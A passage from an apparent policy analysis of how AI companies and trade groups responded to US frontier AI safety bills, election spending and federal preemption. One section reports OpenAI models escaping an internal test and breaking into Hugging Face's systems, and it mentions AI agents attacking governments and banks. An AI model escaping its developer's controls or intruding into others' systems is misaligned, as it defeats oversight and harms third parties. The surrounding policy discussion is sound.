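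Senate Republican leader John Curran complained on 13 May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Lawmakers then added rules on auditors' qualifications, but Linero repeated the objection on 20 May.

All of these complaints concern the audits. It matters more for comparing the bills whether the same groups also opposed the rest of SB 315, because the rest was mostly the same as SB 53.

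| Group | What it wanted | Objections to the parts shared with SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Clearer national standards and certification for audits | None in its reported testimony |
| American Innovators Network | The same framework in all three states, without audits | The revenue threshold and the definition of a frontier model |
| CCIA | A veto, and a study before any audit mandate | None |
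| NetChoice | A veto, or at least removal of the audits | Vague definitions, in its May testimony only |
| CTA | A delay until California and New York had results | Broad duties for low-risk models; no clear safe harbour; unclear liability for modified models |
| Chamber of Progress | Votes against the bill | Called the bill "all liability and no standards" |

CCIA had narrowed its objections the most clearly. It had fought RAISE and opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, but its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) criticised only the audits. It recommended following Virginia, where a law orders officials to study whether the state could license independent organisations to assess AI systems. Still, CCIA asked Pritzker to veto the whole bill, which would also have blocked the SB 53 provisions.

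The Illinois governor also had the option of sending the bill back with changes. In her 2 June veto request, Bos asked him to strike only the audit section if he found "merit in its remaining provisions". This request doesn't endorse those provisions, but a group determined to keep the SB 53 text out of Illinois would be unlikely to suggest it.

Besides criticizing the audits, Bos had told the committee a week earlier that the bill banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and that its child safety rules depended on the vague idea of severe emotional distress. The National Law Review's summary of the signed act mentions neither the ban nor the child safety rules. The ban resembles the one in the original RAISE Act, and the child safety rules resemble those in SB 3261, so NetChoice may have been using the wrong text or an outdated one. Bos left both complaints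 out of the veto request. Neither her statement to the committee nor the veto request repeated NetChoice's First Amendment objection to RAISE's disclosure rules.

The American Innovators Network (AIN) came close to endorsing a common standard. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, complained that audits broke a principle "that we set out at the very beginning", which was that three states would all follow "the same framework" in the first year of such laws. AIN had complained in December that New York's law added to a patchwork, so by May it seems to have been defending the arrangement it had criticised.

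CTA (2026) still opposed SB 315, and removing the audits would not have answered all its complaints. It raised the shortage of auditors, but also urged Illinois to wait until other states could evaluate their laws, and warned that the bill would probably lower Illinois's ranking in CTA's scorecard of innovation-friendly states. Chamber of Progress, which lists Google, Apple, Amazon and a16z as partners, also asked legislators to reject the bill. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, was wrong to call the bill "all liability", because the amended version created no new right to sue over harm.

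So TechNet, CCIA and, to a lesser extent, AIN and NetChoice had narrowed their opposition to the audits. This is limited evidence that they had changed their minds about the other provisions, because the largest developers already had to follow nearly the same text in California and New York and would have gained little by keeping it out of Illinois. The groups might still have opposed those provisions if no state had passed them.

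### The cost to start-ups

Kudon told senators that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers, which would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers and lobbyists. But the audit rule applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins's summary of the act. Companies that size can afford lawyers. The threshold counts affiliates' revenue, so the rule could apply to a small laboratory with a rich parent company, but the parent could pay the cost of complying.

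Kudon replied that smaller companies that build on large open-source models could meet the definition of a frontier developer. Even if he was right, these companies would not need an audit unless they also passed the revenue threshold, though they would have to publish a short report when they released a model and report serious incidents.

He also argued that the threshold would protect fewer companies as the industry grew, because $500 million in revenue was "actually not that much money". More companies may well cross it, but a company with that much revenue is a poor example of a start-up that can't pay for legal advice.

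His last argument was that start-ups might lose the open models they adapt for lawyers or doctors. This is more plausible, since a start-up can suffer from a law that doesn't apply to it. The AI Alliance had made a similar point about RAISE, whose release ban gave developers a real reason to keep their models closed. SB 315 gives them much less reason, because a developer can release a model openly and still pass an audit of its own framework. Start-ups may also face indirect costs. The National Law Review expected developers to revise their customer contracts, and developers could also raise prices to pay for audits. Those costs would probably be much smaller than the cost of hiring an auditor.

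### Outside evaluators in Massachusetts and California

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate went further than Illinois's SB 315. It would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds over the proposal with the companies it had agreed with on SB 315. Anthropic presumably supported the proposal, since it had helped write the audit rules in Illinois and claimed to be the first AI lab to support that bill.

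Massachusetts evaluations would happen three times as often as Illinois audits, but the difference in what they assess is probably more important. An Illinois auditor can approve a developer that follows a weak framework, while a Massachusetts evaluator would have to judge how dangerous the model itself is, so the developer would no longer decide what the evaluator measured. NetChoice's complaint about missing standards would also be stronger in Massachusetts, because researchers still disagree about how to measure catastrophic risk.

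Two California bills introduced in 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405, proposed parts of the system that critics of audits said was missing. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state. SB 813 would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over harm. SB 3444 also offered developers legal protection in return for safety measures, but it only required them to publish their own documents, while SB 813 required an outside organisation to vouch for the measures.

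### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. California's reporting rules did not require it to, because they cover most incidents only if somebody dies or is injured.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

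These would go beyond extra reporting. SB 53 mostly lets developers choose their own precautions, whereas a duty to monitor models in training would require a specific one. In 2024 OpenAI opposed any state oversight of frontier safety, but two years later it was asking California to oversee more of its work.

But the proposal was narrow. OpenAI defined the incidents as those in which a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would leave out a model that escaped from a test without breaking into anyone else's systems, or one that damaged another company's systems without exposing its data. The request also came after a public embarrassment, when asking for regulation was an obvious way to show concern. Still, OpenAI could have promised to monitor its own models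 without asking for a law that would let the state penalise it for failing to.

### Utah's HB 286

Utah's HB 286 was closer to SB 53 than any of these proposals, and the White House opposed it outright. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, wrote the bill. It covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. The bill's main addition to SB 53's requirements was a child protection plan for chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use.

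On 12 February, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". California's business lobby had said much the same about SB 1047, but that bill contained audits, a shutdown rule and liability for harm, whereas HB 286 mainly required disclosure. Calling HB 286 unfixable suggests that the administration objected to any state regulation of frontier developers, an objection no amendment could have resolved.

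The White House's position probably mattered more than a trade association's letter would have, though it is not evidence of what any company thought. HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent, but after the White House's letter, the Senate did not pass it. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he went on to win the seat.

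## Election spending and the push for a federal law

The White House had industry allies who also wanted to keep states out of frontier regulation. One was Leading the Future, the super PAC that began advertising against Bores while Hochul was rewriting his bill. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that the group wanted a federal framework instead of state rules.

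a16z launched Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million behind it, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* named its other funders as Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, his wife Anna, and the AI company Perplexity. By September 2026 donors had given it $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The group passes money to two committees that buy advertising, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones.

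Leading the Future (2025) said it would back candidates who wanted "a smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework for AI". In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission, Campaign Legal Center (2026) described the same network as dedicated to electing candidates who oppose regulating the industry. The group's own announcements make it hard to choose between these descriptions, because they listed goals such as creating jobs, protecting children and staying ahead of China, but no requirements for developers.

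### Who paid

The published lists of large donors name Brockman, not OpenAI, although his donations are often treated as the company's. Some of his colleagues supported the other side. A snapshot of Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* from early June 2026 showed that OpenAI employees had given Bores $57,500, Anthropic employees had given him $186,000, and staff at Google, Microsoft and Meta had given smaller sums. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2026 and planned to give another $25 million, but backed out after OpenAI employees objected strongly.

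Meta, by contrast, spent as a company. It launched a bipartisan super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation of AI, as Gold reported, and set up a separate committee for California politics. Meta had registered no position on SB 53, so its super PACs give better evidence than its lobbying record that it objected to state AI laws in general, though they don't show what it thought of any particular bill.

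Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network called Public First to support candidates who wanted more regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's advocacy arm, Public First Action, in February 2026. By September the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News.

It is less clear how much of Anthropic's money was spent on elections. Transformer described one of Public First's super PACs as indirectly funded by Anthropic, but also reported that the company's donations could not be used to influence elections. If so, Anthropic paid for the network's other work, which could still have freed other donors' money for campaigns.

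### The primary in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future chose Bores as its first target in November 2025, about a month before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. He was then one of several Democrats hoping to succeed Jerrold Nadler in Congress. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that he was far from the front-runner, and the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance. By the time of the primary, he was still the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed.

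Press reports give different totals for the race, partly because they cover different dates and committees. The table's early June figures come from Transformer's tracker, which is based on federal filings. The final figure for Think Big comes from Transformer's page on that committee, *Think Big* (2026), and the other final figures are from Transformer's coverage after the vote.

| Committee | Backers | Position on Bores | Spent by early June | Spent in total |
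|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against | $4.17m | $8.16m |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | For | $3.01m | More than $13m |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive | For | $1.90m | $3.3m |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people with links to AI safety | For | $0.58m | $2.5m |

Much of the spending in support of Bores came in the last two weeks before the vote. On 9 June, Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) put its spending at $3.9 million, so it must have spent over $9 million after that. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) already showed $6.46 million in spending by the same date. Bloomberg's count, carried by NDTV Profit, put Public First's total for Bores at $15 million, somewhat above the figure in the table.

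The pro-safety groups therefore outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. But former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Micah Lasher, Bores's main opponent. Together, his money and Think Big's came to about $18 million on Lasher's side, compared with about $19 million from the groups supporting Bores.

Lasher won the primary on 23 June by 39% to 35%, with most of the votes counted. He had cosponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, so Leading the Future had helped one of the act's supporters defeat its author. In his victory speech, he said he wouldn't take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the race.

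Leading the Future probably did not decide the result. Lasher had been Nadler's protégé and Hochul's director of policy, and both endorsed him. The advertisements attacked Bores for working at Palantir, a data analysis company, and for taking donations from its employees, so a vote against him was not necessarily a vote against AI regulation. Transformer noted that the attacks also brought him favourable national coverage and a lot of money. His odds on Kalshi had risen to 31% by the day before the vote.

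Transformer compared the campaign to one by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 as a warning to other politicians. Think Big fits this comparison, since it spent nearly six times as much against Bores as it did on Jesse Jackson Jr., the candidate it supported most heavily.

### The midterm elections

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, according to NDTV Profit. Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Win rates are a poor measure of influence here because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had said little about AI. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler found in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both networks had largely stayed out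 of the general election after fighting each other in the primaries.

Scott Wiener won a seat in the House. Public First had transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the Florida governorship, but he then publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ron Conway, the investor who had helped Hochul raise money, said in October that he would not donate to the group again.

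Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. This hurt the campaign against state laws, though Leading the Future could still expect some influence over a federal law. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needed 60 votes in the Senate. The Democrats will have 56, so any bill needs Republican support, and President Trump could veto it.

### What the federal bill would require

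Opponents of SB 53 and RAISE often said that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate frontier AI. Their response to a federal bill with the same duties would show whether they meant it. Their responses to earlier federal efforts could not show this, because those efforts mostly aimed to stop state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

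The first serious candidate was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that it took many of its safety provisions from the state laws. In return, it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought this preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

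The sponsors moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on 23 July. The bill covers the same frontier models as SB 53 but requires much more of their developers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $500m in revenue in the previous year | More than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI development spending over three years |
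| Safety framework | Must cover listed topics; the developer decides how strict it is | Must meet minimum federal requirements |
| Outside checks | None | Yearly audit of compliance; the largest developers also need continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury | Always reportable |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
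| Maximum fine | $1m per violation; large developers only | $1m per violation for each day it continues; any frontier developer |
| Power to stop a model | None | Yes, if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

The continuing assessments would apply to developers that have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Unlike Illinois auditors, the assessors would judge whether a developer's framework was good enough, and would report at least every six months. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves even more to the assessor's judgement than the audit standards NetChoice complained about in Illinois.

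The emergency power goes further than anything in SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, its release or even its use inside the company that developed it. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding of danger. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

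The FRONTIER Act would also treat some start-ups more harshly than SB 53 does. The hypothetical start-up with a $200 million model and no revenue would not count as a large developer under either. But the FRONTIER Act would require it to include the results of its risk assessments in its reports and, unlike SB 53, would allow the start-up to be fined for breaking the rules.

These differences limit the FRONTIER Act's value as a test of why opponents objected to SB 53. Since the federal duties are heavier, an opponent's support for the FRONTIER Act would be strong evidence that it had objected to regulation by states. Opposing the Act would not show that the opponent's call for a national law had been insincere, because it might accept SB 53's duties if Congress imposed them.

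### Section 9(b)

In return, industry would get section 9(b), which would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, probably including negligence law. They could also regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own agencies.

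The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315, which had all been enacted already, although the word "new" might suggest that laws already in force would survive. The clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft, which would also have overridden a California law on disclosing training data, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). However, the June draft's preemption would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it, while section 9 has no expiry date.

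Large developers would not have to publish a federal safety framework until a year after the bill became law, but section 9 has no such delay. AVERI, an institute that studies how to verify and evaluate AI, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise, the most advanced models could temporarily be subject to fewer disclosure rules than before Congress acted.

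### Who endorsed it

On 28 July, Lori Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, which collected praise for the bill from people at nine organisations. In it, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had just criticised the June draft, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, said the bill was meaningfully better than the draft but still had important issues. Several of the others also wanted changes, so not all of this praise is an endorsement.

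Trahan quoted no AI developer, venture capital firm or large technology trade association. This is only weak evidence that they opposed the bill, because a sponsor chooses whom to quote and companies may prefer to negotiate privately. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said disclosure and third-party audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates, as Saxena reported.

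The June draft of the Great American AI Act offers better evidence about BSA, an opponent of SB 53 that had objected to audits in California. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that BSA supported the draft, which included both audits and preemption, as did the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group. BSA may have disliked the audits and accepted them to get preemption, but its stated preference for federal rules was evidently more than an excuse. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that other industry groups opposed the draft, as did labour and civil society groups.

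### What the other opponents wanted from Congress

a16z had set out its own terms in December 2025, in a roadmap for federal AI legislation. It wanted Congress to prevent states from regulating how companies develop models while leaving them free to punish harmful uses. It also proposed a national transparency standard, under which developers would disclose basic facts such as who had built a model and what it was for.

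This was a real concession from a16z, which in 2024 had objected to any regulation of developers before release. But the facts it was now willing to disclose resemble those in the short report that SB 53 requires from every frontier developer, which was never the controversial part of the law. a16z did not offer to accept safety frameworks or incident reports like those in SB 53, so its federal proposal was considerably weaker than the state law it had criticised. The FRONTIER Act is far stricter than both.

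OpenAI has moved closer to accepting duties like those in the bill. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, and in September it called for mandatory national safety rules. Chris Lehane described the industry's turn to state lawmaking as "reverse federalism", according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026). The idea seems to be that states adopt matching laws first and Congress then turns them into a national standard. This fits OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill and the rewritten RAISE Act.

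It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's claim in 2024 that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Stan suggested that the company's positions are consistent if its concern is who writes the rules. That is plausible, but OpenAI also had a simpler reason to change its approach. Congress had passed nothing, and states were legislating with or without the company's support. OpenAI's call for mandatory rules does not settle whether it would accept the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, and Brockman was meanwhile helping to fund a group that had not committed to any particular duties.

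CCIA has argued for preemption mainly on economic grounds. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). He expected about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as AI was adopted faster, so the total depends heavily on how much state laws would slow adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it gives little indication of the cost of a few frontier safety laws that bind only the largest developers.

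When the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the urgency but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge". CCIA wants a single set of national rules but has not said which of SB 53's duties it would accept in them. Its objection to audits in Illinois would also apply to the FRONTIER Act, although the federal bill would create a process for licensing assessors.

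xAI took its objection to a state law to court. It sued to block Colorado's AI law, even though Elon Musk had said in 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047. The two positions are compatible. Colorado's law was about discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, while SB 1047 was about catastrophes, which Musk has long said he fears. The suit shows that xAI doesn't accept state AI regulation in general, but it is poor evidence that Musk had changed his mind about frontier safety laws.

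### The November rewrite

After the midterms, Trahan changed the bill's preemption provision, the part industry had most reason to want. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version with "floor" preemption, under which federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast.

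Section 9(b) as introduced would have blocked the Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months, because the proposal would have imposed a new duty on developers in one of the three covered areas. Under a federal floor, Massachusetts could probably go ahead, because its evaluations would be more frequent than the federal minimum of one report every six months. Developers would then have to follow the federal law and any stricter state laws, so most of the patchwork that CCIA, BSA and OpenAI had complained about could remain.

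The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

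If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will have a large majority in the next House, and Wiener will be a member, but sponsors may struggle to win the Republican senators they need for a bill with only floor preemption. By late November, CCIA had not said whether it would accept a federal floor. Schruers was due to argue the industry's side at a panel on preemption in Washington on 1 December.

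## Ideology, precedent, commercial interest or objections to the text

CCIA has not said whether it would accept a federal floor, and few of the other organisations have said which law they would accept. The best evidence of their reasons is therefore how their positions changed from bill to bill. In the table, "softened" covers anything from narrower objections to full support, so some organisations marked this way still asked for a veto of a later bill. "None known" means the organisation has no public position on record.

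| Organisation | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed | Criticised the passed bill, welcomed the rewrite | Supported | Softened |
| OpenAI | Opposed | None registered; sought another way to comply | Welcomed the rewrite | Supported | Softened |
| Google | Oppose unless amended | None registered | Lobbied; no public position known | None known | Softened, on weak evidence |
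| IBM | Opposed | None registered | None known | None known | Softened, on weak evidence |
| Meta | Concerns | None registered | Lobbied; no public position known | None known | Unknown on the bills; sharpened in election spending |
| Microsoft | Neutral | None registered | None known | None known | Unknown |
| xAI | Musk said California should probably pass it | None registered | None known | None known | Unknown |
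| a16z | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed the passed bill | None known | Unchanged in argument; sharpened in election spending |
| Y Combinator | Opposed | None known | Backed the push for a veto | None known | Unchanged up to RAISE as passed; unknown since |
| American Innovators Network | None known | Objected to rules on models | Sought a veto, then thanked Hochul but disliked the patchwork | Accepted the shared framework, opposed audits | Softened |
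| CalChamber | Asked for a veto | Oppose unless amended | None known | None known | Softened |
| TechNet | Asked for a veto | Oppose unless amended | None known | Objected to audits | Softened |
| CCIA | Asked for a veto | Oppose unless amended | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto because of audits | Softened |
| NetChoice | Asked for a veto | None registered | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto, or removal of audits | Softened |
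| AI Alliance | Concerns | None known | Opposed the passed bill | None known | Unknown |
| BSA | None known | Opposed | None known | None known | Unknown |
| Chamber of Progress | Asked for a veto | Opposed | Asked for a veto | Opposed | Unchanged |
| CTA | Supported the veto | Opposed | None known | Opposed | Unchanged |

No organisation in the table is known to have taken a harder formal position on SB 53 than on SB 1047. The clearest cases of persistent opposition are a16z, Chamber of Progress and CTA, and a16z has written by far the most about its reasons.

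### What each explanation predicts

The simplest explanation is that opponents meant what they wrote. SB 1047's critics cited particular clauses, and some of their complaints were reasonable, such as their objection to compulsory audits without agreed standards. If those clauses were the problem, opposition should fall as lawmakers remove them, and any remaining complaints should be about the clauses that remain.

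Companies following a precedent strategy oppose a law they could easily comply with because it may lead to stronger laws or be copied by other states. Once a state has defined frontier models and set up an office to receive reports, a later legislature can tighten the rules with a short amendment. If this explanation is right, companies would oppose any state law, however mild, but accept similar rules from Congress, since federal preemption would remove the risk of copies.

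The fear behind this strategy was reasonable. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener predicted that the audit requirements he had lost might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two months later he released an expert panel's recommendations, which went much further. The panel wanted the state to be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system if its developer refused to act. It also proposed independent testing of models, whistleblower protection for contractors, and a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, according to Jefferson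 Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

But SB 53 may not have caused any of this. Newsom convened the panel after AI agents attacked governments, banks and private companies, and he might have done so even if California had no frontier law. SB 1047's ideas came back even though he vetoed it. State laws can also get weaker. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, by the blogger lockestep1776, reports that Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026, a few weeks after xAI sued to block it, and that the replacement left out the original's duty of care and risk assessments.

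Ideology here means accelerationism, the view that AI development should go as fast as possible and that restraining it is harmful. The argument is serious if AI will cure diseases and prevent accidents, because some people would then die during any delay, and even a small burden on developers would need a large and well-evidenced benefit to justify it. If ideology explains the industry's reactions, we should expect opposition to regulation at every level of government, including Congress, and from people who have little money at stake.

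If commercial interest explains the reactions, positions should follow companies' exposure to the laws and their investments. A developer that already publishes a safety framework should object less to SB 53 than one that doesn't, and an investor in small developers should resist rules that favour large ones. But this explanation can fit almost any position after the fact, because support can be read as a wish to burden rivals and opposition as a wish to save money. It is useful only if a company's business shows in advance which side it should take.

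Compliance costs alone can't show whether commercial interest shaped the largest developers' reactions. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A yearly audit or a $1 million fine hardly matters to a company that size, but a delayed release or a large damages award could matter a great deal. Commercial interest should therefore show up mainly in what these companies say about liability and the power to stop a model.

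### a16z's objections against the later laws

A more direct test is whether SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act met the ten objections in the letter a16z sent Wiener in August 2024. The table shows the result for each objection, numbered as in the account of the 2024 campaign.

| a16z's objection to SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Thresholds would catch start-ups | Mostly met: the main duties start at $500m in revenue | Mostly met, in the same way |
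| 2. Officers could face perjury charges over risk certifications | Met | Met |
| 3. New civil liability, audits and court-ordered shutdowns | Mostly met: fines of up to $1m remain | Mostly met: fines of up to $3m remain |
| 4. Key terms were vague | Partly met: "reasonable assurance" has gone, but critics also call "catastrophic risk" vague | Partly met, in the same way |
| 5. Developers would have to build a kill switch before training | Met | Met |
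| 6. Open-source developers got no real protection | Mostly met: no shutdown duty or release ban, but no exemption either | Mostly met, in the same way |
| 7. Nothing tied the duties to doing business in the state | Probably still applies: the law covers anyone who trains a frontier model | Partly met: the disclosure statement is a condition of operating in New York |
| 8. The law regulated developers before they offered a product | Still applies | Still applies |
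| 9. The law burdened interstate commerce | Still applies, with less force | Still applies, with less force |
| 10. Existing law already punished the harms | Still applies | Still applies |

SB 53 wholly or mostly met five of the seven objections to particular clauses, but none of the three general objections. If the clauses had been a16z's main concern, the firm should have softened its opposition at least as much as CalChamber did.

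However, a16z's objections went beyond the wording of individual clauses. After listing its complaints about the text, a16z wrote that there were "more fundamental legal issues with the bill", meaning the burden on interstate commerce, the reach beyond California's borders and the overlap with existing law. All three remain at least partly in SB 53, so a16z could keep opposing the lighter laws without contradicting its letter.

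Its complaint about start-ups is harder to defend. In *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, a mid-2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, said that if lawmakers wanted to cover companies able to bear the costs, revenue thresholds were "clearly the policy vehicle that gets you there". In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup*, he again argued for thresholds based on a company's presence in the market rather than on computing or training costs. The revenue threshold in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act was close to what Perault had asked for, but Collin McCune of a16z still said SB 53 put start-ups at a disadvantage.

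One possible reply comes from Perault's interview, in which he said that a16z most feared a law aimed at five to fifteen companies, because regulators who expect a concentrated market may create one. That could happen under a licensing system, or under a cost threshold that covers a start-up before it has any income. It is much less likely under SB 53, which gives a small developer fewer duties than its largest competitors. The worry made more sense at the time of the interview, when RAISE still had its cost threshold. But Perault repeated the American Innovators Network's mistake about that threshold when he said that many $25 million models could add up to it.

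The interstate commerce objection has lasted better. Ramaswamy and Perault were still pressing it in *The Evidence Gap* (April 2026), where they wrote that judges almost never have the data to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits well. This undermines a16z's own claim in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits to California were "essentially nil", since the firm had no better data than a judge would. The law is also unsettled, so lawyers could hold a16z's view in good faith even if a court would reject it. A speaker in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained* said that the Supreme Court had upheld a California law in a "very splintered decision" that left much confusion.

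As the bills shifted from regulating conduct to requiring disclosure, a16z raised a new objection. Perault told The Cognitive Revolution that many transparency proposals probably violated the First Amendment, particularly those that required companies to speculate about long-run harm. The 2024 letter had not made this argument, although SB 1047 also required developers to publish documents. When new objections replace old ones that have lapsed, the wording of the bill probably isn't the main source of the opposition, though a new text can fairly attract new objections.

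### "Regulate use, not development"

The best defence of a16z is that one of its objections applies to all of these bills. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argued that governments have traditionally regulated how people use technology rather than how they build it. The law punishes someone who attacks another person with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. Lawmakers likewise placed no duties on the basic protocols behind the internet, websites and email, while people who used them to break the law remained accountable.

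SB 1047, SB 53, SB 315 and both versions of RAISE put duties on whoever trains a model, so anyone who holds Perault's principle should oppose all of them, even if a lighter bill is less bad. He published the essay eight months before Newsom signed SB 53, and the 2024 letter already contained a version of the argument, so a16z did not invent it to justify opposing disclosure rules. People outside the firm share it too. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, preferred the new California laws to SB 1047 but complained that some still placed burdens on models instead of applications.

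Under this principle, Perault wanted governments to enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, and said prosecutors might need technical training to build cases involving AI. In his podcast interview with Nathan Labenz, he added that some existing laws might need changes. He also doubted that safety documents would do much good, since a company can publish a protocol and still have accidents. This is a fair criticism of SB 53, which sets no standard for the quality of a framework. Labenz accepted that such documents were a weak safeguard but said they would at least keep the public from "flying blind".

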